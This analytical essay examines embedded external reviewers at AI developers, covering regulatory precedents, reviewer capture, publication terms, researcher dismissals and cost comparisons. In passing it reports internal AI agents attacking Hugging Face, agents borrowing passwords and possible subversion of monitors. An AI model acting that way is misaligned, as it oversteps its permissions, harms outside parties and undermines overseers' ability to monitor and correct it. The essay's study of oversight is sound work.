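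The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had relied heavily on audits of Boeing's paperwork. Mike Whitaker, then its head, told Congress later in 2024 that this approach had been too hands-off. The agency put more inspectors in the factories of Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, where they could watch the work and talk to mechanics. If crews often opened door plugs without recording it, an inspector on the floor might learn of the practice even without seeing it happen on this aircraft.

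But the FAA also learned a good deal from a short audit. Right after the accident, it spent six weeks examining both companies and reported many apparent breaches of quality-control rules. The auditors went into the factories and looked at how people did the work, so what they examined may have mattered more than how long they stayed.

It is too early to say whether the resident inspectors have made Boeing's aircraft better. In October 2025, after reviewing Boeing's production lines, the FAA allowed the company to raise 737 MAX production from 38 to 42 aircraft a month, which reflects the regulator's greater confidence in the company. But by then Boeing had also replaced its chief executive, expanded training and changed its own inspections, and the production limit had given workers more time. Isolating the inspectors' effect would require defect rates from a comparable factory where the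 FAA had kept its old approach.

### How people behave when inspectors are present

Inspection can prevent failures as well as find them. The thrifts stopped adding to their extra risk when the visiting supervisors arrived, perhaps before the supervisors had corrected much. Hospitals provide a clearer test because the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, makes unannounced visits that last a few days.

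Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared Medicare patients admitted during these unannounced visits with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. About 7.0% of patients admitted during a visit died within 30 days, compared with 7.2% of the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was about 0.12 percentage points, or roughly one fewer death per 800 admissions. The confidence interval nearly included zero, so the effect may be very small. The researchers could not identify what staff did differently during visits, but hospitals could not have selected sicker or healthier patients because they did not know when a visit was coming.

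At an AI company, engineers may read an agent's requests more carefully because a reviewer sits nearby, and this may stop a harmful action. But the reviewer will then see a company that is safer than it was before the review, and may conclude that the approval process works well without supervision. Comparing approval times from before and after the reviewers arrived would help reveal this change in behavior.

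The hospital study found a lower death rate only in the weeks of the visits, which suggests that any improvement from a short inspection fades quickly. Unannounced visits at irregular intervals might preserve more of the effect, because staff could not predict them. The study does not show whether permanent inspectors would keep staff careful or whether staff would get used to them.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

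Resident inspectors in these industries have legal authority. A nuclear plant's operator cannot remove inspectors because it dislikes a finding, and a bank that ignores its supervisors risks a fine or limits on its growth. METR is at Anthropic by agreement and can only recommend changes. Charnock and colleagues propose a partial substitute for legal authority, in which a named senior employee is accountable for the company's response and the company publishes which recommendations it will adopt. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and particularly serious ones eventually to a government body.

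The studies of bank supervision measured detection and enforcement together, so they probably overstate what reviewers without enforcement powers would achieve. A thrift that expects an examiner to order changes has a stronger reason to be cautious than a developer that expects a critical paragraph in a report. Lawmakers have begun to require some outside scrutiny of AI. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. It does not place anyone inside the company permanently.

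Inspectors elsewhere also have more settled standards. A bank examiner can compare capital with a legal minimum, and a meat inspector knows which signs of disease rule out a carcass. AI reviewers have no agreed figure for how much of an agent's activity a developer must monitor, or how often a monitor may fail, so they have to argue that a weakness matters before they can ask anyone to fix it. A long stay may help by letting them show how the weakness affects daily work. Established standards also carry a risk, because inspectors may stop looking for problems that experts have agreed are unlikely, as the 1993 judgement about reactor lids showed.

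Reactors change slowly, so an inspector's knowledge of a plant stays useful for years. AI developers change their systems far more often, and a resident inspector would have to keep relearning them. Banks are probably a closer comparison, since a trading office can build up a dangerous position within a few months. JPMorgan's examiners were at the bank while one of its offices did this, and the losses still surprised them.

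## Can reviewers stay independent during a long stay?

Critics of long stays worry most about capture, the drift of reviewers towards the interests or outlook of those they review. This can happen without bribery or bad faith. A resident reviewer eats lunch with the engineers whose work she criticises, and may know that a harsh paragraph will prevent one of them from being promoted. She may also hope to work for the company herself, since developers hire from the same small field.

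The same hope can affect a whole organisation. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, but an assessor that might sell itself to the company it reviews has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Reviewers also depend on continued access. A team that wants next quarter's logs may soften this quarter's report, and may justify this by telling itself that keeping access does more good than one blunt sentence. People also get used to faults. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Hot gas had damaged the booster rockets' seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable to the engineers. An AI reviewer who has seen twenty agents borrow a password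 without harm may treat the next case as routine.

Some of these pressures begin before a reviewer has had time to make friends. In 2009, Columbia University professor David Beim examined how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised banks. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." That is one person's impression, but METR and Redwood Research described a similar pressure after only six days at OpenAI. According to Reuters, they edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

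Reviewers who depend on a developer for access sometimes criticise it anyway. METR had already reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports when it examined the section on automated research in a third, in May 2026. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the sample size and wording of the staff survey behind it. Five months later Anthropic gave METR employee-level access. But METR is unusually well known, and a smaller evaluator could not count on the same treatment. Redwood is less exposed because it depends less on access. Its head, Buck Shlegeris, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

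### What the extra knowledge is worth

Reviewers also learn things during a long stay that improve their scrutiny. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that, for many risks, the way a company runs and supervises a model matters as much as the model's own properties. One example is how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Reviewers may need months to see how often staff follow a procedure that takes an hour to read.

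Whether the knowledge outweighs the loss of independence depends on what share of the faults a reviewer recognises and what share of those she reports. If a newcomer recognises 20% of the faults she comes across and reports 95% of those, she reports 19% of all the faults. If after a year she recognises 60% but has grown friendly with the staff and reports only 60% of those, she reports 36%. She would report a smaller share than she did as a newcomer only if she reported less than about a third of the faults she recognised.

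These figures are invented, and the calculation favors the long stay by counting all faults equally. A captured reviewer is most likely to leave out the faults that embarrass her hosts, and those may be the serious ones. Nobody has measured either rate for AI reviewers, but researchers have studied what happens when inspectors and auditors return to places they know.

### Inspectors who come back

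In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply international brands. Audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, and more when the team had more experience or training. Familiarity with a factory therefore seemed to make auditors less effective, even though experience gained at many factories seemed to help them.

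When an auditor returns to a factory and finds fewer violations, the factory may have fixed the earlier problems or the auditor may have become more lenient. Statistical adjustment can only partly separate the two. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) provides a better check by comparing the results of plant inspections by the FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, with later product recalls. If a plant had really improved, a clean report should have been a good sign for its products. Instead, inspection results became a poorer guide to future recalls as the same inspector returned to the same plant.

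Neither study assigned inspectors at random, so the plants that repeatedly had the same inspector may have differed from the rest in other ways. Both studies also involved inspectors who visit for a few days and leave. A resident reviewer becomes more familiar with a site than these inspectors do, but also sees far more of it, and the studies cannot show which effect would be larger.

*Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004), however, found no rise in accounting fraud among companies whose auditors had stayed a long time. It compared American companies that had committed fraud with similar companies that had not, and found that fraud was more common in the first three years of an auditor's work for a client than later. A new auditor knows little about the business and has to rely more on what managers say. Companies in trouble may also change auditors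 more often, which would produce the same pattern even if new auditors knew the business well.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because Carcello and Nagy measured how long an accounting firm had kept a client, whereas the inspection studies followed individual people. A firm can replace the people on a job while keeping their notes, their tests and colleagues who remember earlier years, and an organization that evaluates AI could do the same.

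### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Short audits leave no time for friendships to form, but the company under review often pays for them, which is a more direct weakness. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from the audited organisation on a four-step scale. The lowest step is a company reviewing itself, followed by a separate team inside the company, then an outside organisation that the company pays, and finally an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access. They write that the audited company pays for most outside audits of algorithms today. In the factory study, auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did.

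The best test of what payment does comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where law required certain industrial plants to have a yearly pollution audit. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator on an experiment with 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

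- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, many auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit, whatever the true figure. Auditors recorded 7% of plants as over the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% were. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. The plants then reduced their pollution, mainly those that had been among the dirtiest.

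The changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show which had the most effect. Paying auditors from a pool might have achieved little if plants had still chosen them, since an auditor who wants to be chosen again has the same reason to please the plant. Several of the old auditors' false readings were also easy to catch because someone else could return and measure again with the same instruments, whereas no instrument can check a judgement that a developer's monitoring is adequate.

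AI reviews so far have adopted only parts of this package. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would embed evaluators at Anthropic, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's contribution directly because of the urgency, but thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out this contradiction. It became more pronounced in October, when Anthropic said it wants evaluators, among other things, to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

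METR and Transluce avoid the direct conflict. METR's *Featured Research* states that the organisation accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though developers have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs, provides its devices and approves the staff Transluce sends. In both cases the developer still chooses its reviewers, as firms did under the old Gujarat system.

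### What reviewers may publish

Anthropic's chief executive wrote in September that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of these people said Anthropic's position in some of the talks had begun to change by 8 October. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

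The terms that followed vary a good deal, even within one company.

| Arrangement | Who decides on publication | What the company may keep out | Whether reviewers may say so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic must approve | anything, in effect | no right announced |
| Anthropic, second tier | the evaluator | material covered by redactions | yes, and may challenge redactions publicly |
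| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | the evaluator | material covered by narrowly defined redactions | yes, and may challenge redactions publicly |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Apollo, in two reports | confidential information, including evidence for conclusions; staff remarks that OpenAI has not attested and Apollo cannot establish independently | yes, including how this affects the conclusions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Transluce | intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | yes, if restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

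Anthropic's tiers differ in access as well as in publication rights. Reuters reports that evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations, those in the second see more, and those in the third have access like an employee's. Anthropic defends the first tier as a trial period in which new evaluators learn how its models work, and it will consider wider rights for SecureBio after the current review. But an evaluator hoping to move up a tier has a reason to please Anthropic in its first report, and readers cannot see what Anthropic declined to approve.

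Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may not redact a result just because it is negative, but it can remove the evidence for a conclusion and leave the conclusion in place. Shlegeris calls this evidence-laundering, a term he applies, without meaning it as an insult, to any report whose conclusions rest on facts it does not state. Readers of such a report cannot draw their own conclusions from the facts, so they have to trust the reviewers' judgement as well as their honesty.

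A reviewer's report is far more useful if the reviewer has the right to describe what is missing. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. If Apollo writes that it found no attempts at subversion in internal use, readers need to know whether it searched every log or only some of them. Transluce has promised to list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

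Reviewers who have seen the full document can also judge whether the redactions are appropriate. For its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted original and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. Readers learn more from this assessment than from the redactions alone, though they still have to trust METR.

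Transluce's agreement has the largest gap in the table because it does not let Transluce publish results about internal models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal model. Transluce can give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with some authority over the company would know about them.

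### The rule on staff conversations

Apollo cannot publish an employee's warning unless it has its own evidence or an attestation, which is OpenAI's formal confirmation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor regularly stops working at weekends. Apollo can check the logs for gaps or, if it has no access to them, ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish the engineer's claim.

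The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and from employees' mistaken claims. But OpenAI also learns from a request for attestation what somebody has told Apollo. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can propose names. If the list is short, OpenAI could often guess who had spoken. NPR adds that if an employee outside the list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

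Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help reviewers find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It said assessors can ask to speak to more people and can seek official statements about things they have learned informally. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers think the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

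### The companies' reasons

Developers have information worth protecting. A competitor could save months of work by learning how a rival trained its best model. Customers who typed private material into a chatbot never agreed to let outsiders read it. A precise description of a gap in monitoring could help someone exploit it before the developer closes it.

The security argument justifies a delay better than a permanent redaction, because the details lose most of their danger once the flaw is fixed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods", a term that security researchers use for the time between telling a company about a flaw and telling the public. A developer could also partly address the problem of customer data by running a reviewer's search over customers' transcripts and returning only counts, though the reviewer could not then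 check what the search had found.

Trade secrets are harder, because the same fact, such as the design of a new model, can be both commercially valuable and important for safety. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says that companies gain power by controlling access. Evaluators "know that it comes at a cost", she told Reuters. The companies were also discussing whether their own employees should watch embedded teams at work. An observer might stop a reviewer from copying a secret, but few engineers would describe their manager's shortcuts while a company observer was listening.

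Critics have proposed their own terms. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter to request independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly and disclose the limits on access.

Reviewers could respond to excessive secrecy by assuming the worst about anything they are not allowed to see. Shlegeris points out that if reviewers make their best guess instead, a developer with something bad to hide benefits from hiding it. But if they assume the worst, their ratings are no longer their honest estimates, and the developer can tell its staff that the reviewers have no idea what is going on. He recalls that some people at Google DeepMind found the website AI Lab Watch less credible after it gave Google a low security score because the company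 had disclosed little.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Publication rights are of limited use if employees are afraid to talk to reviewers. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

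Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigators. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that he had lost his job over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

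OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes its statement that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also agreed with the letter that preserving the ability to monitor models requires an industry-wide commitment. It said it would continue to be very forgiving of honest mistakes and that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns.

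Outsiders cannot settle which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and says it keeps individual employment matters private. The accounts overlap, however. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI dismissed the researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The dispute is therefore largely over whether their conversations with outsiders broke a rule, and whether that was the true reason for the dismissals. Korbak and Balesni both feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but OpenAI announced two planned assessments by METR in November.

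The effect on remaining staff does not depend on whose account is correct. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If OpenAI's account is correct, employees can still lose their jobs over conversations with reviewers the company invited, so they need to know exactly what they may say, but if the researchers' account is correct, keeping to those limits would not protect them.

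A small change in employees' willingness to talk can greatly change a reviewer's chance of hearing about a fault. Suppose five employees know about a fault and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it. The chance that at least one does is 83%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 10%, the chance of hearing from at least one falls to 41%. If only one of the five is on the approved list and the other four stay silent, it falls to 10%. Fear also tends to affect everyone at once, so the true chance could be lower than if each person decided independently.

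A long stay could make employees more open with reviewers, because people are more likely to confide in someone they have known for months. But it also gives the company more time to notice who talks to whom. A written promise would protect staff better than trust alone. It could specify whom employees may speak to, what they may discuss and what happens if someone shares too much by mistake.

### Rotation and cooling-off periods

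Other professions limit how long one person may watch the same organisation. The NRC moves resident inspectors after at most seven years at a nuclear plant. American law requires the partner who leads a listed company's audit to hand over after five years. AI developers change so fast that reviewers might need shorter terms, but a shorter term leaves less time to use what they learn. A reviewer who needs three months to understand the systems would spend a quarter of a one-year stay learning, or half of a six-month one.

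Staggering the replacements reduces the loss. A team of six could give each member a year and replace one person every two months. At any time, one or two members would still be learning, and at least one would have been there for most of a year. A newcomer would also ask why the team had stopped worrying about something, which is useful if the others have come to see a fault as normal. But staff would have to explain their systems to a new person six times a year, and some would stop confiding in reviewers who were about to leave.

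A cooling-off period is meant to stop reviewers from going easy on a company in the hope of a job there. In the United States, senior bank examiners who spent at least two months of their final year at the regulator supervising a bank must wait a year after leaving before they can work for that bank. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments also provide for cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

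Hoping for a job with the developer may not make reviewers lenient. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, studied lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Those who later joined law firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps because toughness showed off their skill. A developer might not value toughness in an evaluator as much as a law firm values it in an opponent.

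Cooling-off periods are hard to staff in a field with few qualified people. If every reviewer worked at a developer for one year and then had to stay away from all developers for the next, a team of six would need twelve people. Two such teams would need 24, about half of METR's full-time staff, which CNBC puts at fewer than 50. A ban that covers only the developer just reviewed would require fewer people, but good candidates may still prefer a job that does not restrict their next one. An evaluator could make up for lost income by paying people during the ban.

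### Outside money and a second team

Outside funding for evaluators is less scarce than it was. CNBC reports that METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Donations free evaluators from relying on developers' fees, but an evaluator whose donors expect danger could be tempted to find it. A pool funded by a levy on all developers would make evaluators less dependent on both donors and individual developers, provided that developers could not choose which evaluators it paid.

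Some lawmakers want the government to license evaluators. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom designed one such scheme, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. California passed two laws on licensed verifiers and AI auditors in September, and a bill in Congress contains a similar provision. Licensing can exclude incompetent evaluators, but if developers still choose and pay the licensed ones, the incentive that distorted the Gujarat audits remains. Evaluators also need access, whoever funds them. OpenAI provided free use of its models for the Hugging Face investigation, but this was useful only because OpenAI also handed over the transcripts.

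A second team off site can check the residents without replacing them, much as independent staff in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. Each quarter it might rate the seriousness of 200 cases the residents had closed, without seeing the residents' ratings or the names of the engineers involved. At ten minutes a case, this takes one person about 33 hours. If the two teams agreed in the first quarter but the residents rated similar cases as much less serious by the fourth, the residents might have begun to see faults as normal. Or they might have learned that the faults were harmless, so the teams would need to discuss the cases on which they differed most.

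The second team would misjudge some cases because it would lack the residents' local knowledge. It would also increase the number of people who see confidential material, which developers already resist. If it checked only the residents' records, it would miss any case a resident chose not to write down, so it would need its own random sample of transcripts as well.

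## What does each approach cost, and when is a short audit enough?

A long embedded review costs far more than a short audit, mainly because it occupies scarce specialists all year. METR's first pilot at Anthropic took one person three weeks, and its similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, took two people three weeks. A resident team of six, the size of METR's at Anthropic, uses 276 person-weeks a year if each member works 46 weeks. That is enough for 92 visits like the first pilot, or 46 like the one at OpenAI. Both visits found previously unknown weaknesses, so a resident team has to find a great deal to be the better use of those specialists.

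### What reviewers spend

Visitors spend a larger share of their time learning the developer's systems than residents do. If a team makes four-week visits and spends the first two weeks of each catching up, half of its working time goes on learning. A resident who needs six weeks at the start, and half a day a week after that to keep up with changes, spends about 22% of the first year on it. Each week of reviewing therefore takes visitors more than one and a half times as much labour as it takes residents. Visits can still take less labour overall if the developer needs only a few weeks of reviewing.

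Keeping secrets also takes work. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model may see its output, and they refer to the model by an animal codename even among themselves. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and the organisation tests and audits its own security at least once a year. Most of this work is the same whether an evaluator does one review or ten, so it burdens small organisations most. The rules also make it harder to notice that two developers' models fail in the same way, because fewer people see the output of both.

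A developer that lets reviewers take material off site depends on their security as well as its own, and precautions do not remove that risk. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Reviewers who use AI models to read transcripts also have to pay for the models, unless the developer does. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI covered about $400,000 of model use.

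Evaluators' funding and staffing give a rough idea of how many resident teams the field could support. At an assumed $400,000 a year per person, including overheads, a team of six costs $2.4 million a year. The roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised over six months of 2026 would pay for about 30 such teams for a year, although METR also intends the money for research on AI capabilities and other projects. But METR has fewer than 50 staff, enough for only eight teams even if they did nothing else, so it is limited more by staff than by money. CNBC reports that another evaluator, Vals AI, which tests how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round.

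Charnock and colleagues expect embedded reviews to burden evaluators more than developers, because few organisations can do them. Standard contracts would reduce the work of setting up each review.

### What the host spends

A developer that hosts reviewers has to vet them, give them laptops and a secure place to work, and supervise their access to sensitive systems. This takes time from engineers, security staff, lawyers and managers. Charnock and colleagues point out that much of this work resembles what a company does for any new employee.

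Answering reviewers' questions may take more staff time than the set-up. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. If each of the six researchers took up five hours of employees' time a week, that would total 30 hours, or three-quarters of a full-time job. That is little time for a large developer, but it may have to come from the few engineers who understand the monitoring.

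A short test through an API avoids most of these costs. A short review of documents avoids fewer, because lawyers may have to check the files for personal data and other material outside the review's scope. A developer can recover some of the expense of an embedded review by reusing its results. For example, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to give the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Charnock and colleagues note that embedded reviewers could supply evidence for these summaries.

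Legal exposure is harder to budget for. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach there. A reviewer's report on an AI developer could likewise become evidence in a lawsuit. While reviews remain voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by refusing them, which may make others less willing to agree to one.

Developers also worry about exposing trade secrets, but other fields have ways to show secrets to outsiders. In American patent cases, the opposing side's experts may read a company's source code only on a secured computer at the company's lawyers' offices. They cannot take copies, and someone logs every inspection. Charnock and colleagues argue that a reviewer bound by a strict cooling-off period could in some respects be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor right away.

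### Can six people review a whole laboratory?

In Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, staff who rotate, and decades of established procedure. Reviewers with an employee's access also receive as many documents as an employee, and Krell expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up. He has seen security audits of large organisations in which two auditors made real discoveries in the areas they had time to examine but didn't get to the rest. He would treat the team's findings as those of a pilot, and wants the number of reviewers to grow as the models become more capable.

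A small team may not have to read everything. Charnock and colleagues note that reviewers can use incident reports and agents' logs to decide which systems to test and which employees to interview.

Whether this reply is a good one depends on what readers want from the review. Suppose a developer has 50 systems, and there is a 50% chance that one of them has a serious fault. In three months, the team can examine ten systems thoroughly enough to find any fault in them. If there is a faulty system, the team has a 20% chance of including it by picking ten at random. Using incident reports to choose might raise that chance to 60%.

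But if the team finds nothing, the chance that a fault exists somewhere falls from 50% to only 44% if the team chose at random, or to 29% if it chose well. Krell is therefore right that six people cannot give assurance about a whole laboratory in one quarter, even though they may be very good at finding individual faults.

### A break-even example

A developer can weigh these costs against the cost of undetected failures. Suppose, for illustration, that two serious failures begin each year, and each costs $100,000 a month until someone finds it. If yearly audits each have a 50% chance of catching a failure, the formula given earlier puts the mean detection delay at 18 months, so each failure costs $1.8 million on average. If a resident team cuts the mean delay to one month, the average falls to $100,000. The saving is 17 months × $100,000 × 2 failures, or $3.4 million for each year's failures.

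With yearly audits, about three undiscovered failures exist at any time, because two begin each year and each lasts a year and a half. A resident team may therefore find several soon after it arrives and then only about two a year, so its early results are a poor guide to its second year. A short audit with the same access might also have found many of those early failures.

Whether $3.4 million justifies a resident team depends on the team's cost and the developer's alternatives. Suppose one audit costs $200,000 and has a 50% chance of catching an existing failure. The resident team costs $3 million a year, with $2.4 million for six reviewers and $600,000 for the host's expenses. The table adds the cost of a year's reviews to the cost of a year's failures.

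| Arrangement | Mean delay | Total cost if a failure costs $20,000 a month | Total cost at $100,000 a month | Total cost at $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | 18 months | $0.9 million | $3.8 million | $36.2 million |
| Quarterly audits | 4.5 months | $1.0 million | $1.7 million | $9.8 million |
| Monthly audits | 1.5 months | $2.5 million | $2.7 million | $5.4 million |
| Resident team | 1 month | $3.0 million | $3.2 million | $5.0 million |

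When failures cost $100,000 a month, the resident team is $0.6 million cheaper than the yearly audit, but quarterly audits are much cheaper than either. Even a team that found every failure on its first day would still cost more than quarterly audits, because the team alone costs $3 million and the total for quarterly audits is $1.7 million. The yearly audit is cheapest when failures cost $20,000 a month, and the resident team is cheapest when they cost $1 million a month.

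The answer also changes if visiting auditors are worse at recognising failures. If each quarterly audit catches 22% of existing failures instead of 50%, the mean delay rises to about 12 months, and the total cost at $100,000 a month equals the resident team's. Below that rate, the team is cheaper. Auditors who work only through an API could easily fall below 22% for faults in monitoring software. Better access might raise their catch rate for much less than a permanent team costs.

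Residents can add less when the developer has a good internal safety team. If the developer's own staff would find failures within three months anyway, the residents save at most two months per failure, or $400,000 a year. If the developer fixes only half of the failures the residents report, the $3.4 million saving falls to $1.7 million.

An agent that breaks into another company can do most of its damage within days, so reviewers have to find the weakness before an agent uses it. Suppose a resident team halves a 1% annual chance of a $1 billion loss. The expected saving is $5 million a year, more than the team costs. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected saving is only $500,000. An estimate of such a small chance can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so this calculation is not enough to decide whether to guard against a rare disaster.

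A developer may also count only its own losses. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying the Hugging Face attack brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The attack also harmed Hugging Face, which had no say in how closely anyone reviewed OpenAI's tests.

### When a short audit is enough

A short audit is usually enough for a system that rarely changes and fails in familiar ways, if its logs are complete and its errors do limited harm. For example, a clinic might use a fixed version of an AI tool to write appointment reminders and keep every message. The most likely serious error is a wrong time or date. An auditor can compare a year of messages with the appointment book in a few days and set up a program that repeats the comparison every night. The auditor can then come back when the vendor releases a new version, so a resident reviewer would have almost nothing to do.

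If one of these conditions is missing, a company can often choose something cheaper than a resident team. If its logs are incomplete, it can repair its logging and hold the audit a few months later. If a system changes every week but fails in known ways, the company can run the same automatic tests on each version. Even when errors can do severe harm, as with a hospital's sepsis model, an analyst with good records can check the model every few months if it isn't being changed. For a low-risk system whose failures are hard to predict, hiring a different auditor each year may produce more new ideas than keeping the same one.

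A long embedded review is easiest to justify when the system changes often, nobody knows what kinds of failure to expect, and a failure could do severe harm. The agents that developers use internally fit this description, since their tools and permissions change frequently and few people had expected hundreds of them to organise an attack through a message board. Charnock and colleagues, who have the most advanced developers in mind, concede that continuous reviews may not be worth their cost where systems change slowly and periodic reviews give similar assurance, but they expect such cases to be uncommon. Stable systems may be much more common among the many organisations that use someone else's model for a narrow purpose.

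### Continuous checks need a starting point

Continuous review can be done by people or by software. Charnock and colleagues want reviewers to stay at the developer. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has published TS 104 008, a method for continuous, largely automatic checks. It supports compliance with the EU's AI Act, particularly for systems that change over time, according to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026). ETSI describes it as a way to turn general legal requirements into criteria that an organisation can monitor.

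In the method that Brown (2026) describes in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, the organisation first gathers every requirement that applies to its AI system into one document, then turns these requirements into measurements and thresholds that software can check. For example, a rule that people must oversee important decisions might become a requirement that a named employee approves at least 99% of them. From then on, software repeatedly collects evidence, compares it with the thresholds, updates the system's status and follows up on problems. The organisation can use the results to assess itself or have an outside body review them. An accredited body can also issue a "living certificate", which it renews or withdraws as new evidence arrives.

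Brown runs BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems. He agrees that a single audit soon becomes outdated, but denies that continuous checks can replace it. Clause 5.1 of the standard, as he quotes it, requires the people who rely on the checks to formally approve the plan before the checks start, and again only when the system, its data or its requirements change significantly. Under clause 6.3.3, an outside auditor must verify or formally accept the scope and the measurements. Brown regards this approval as a point-in-time audit of the monitoring. The monitoring is itself software and may be wrong. If another program checks it, that program must be checked too, and so on until a person independently examines the evidence, which he thinks can take weeks.

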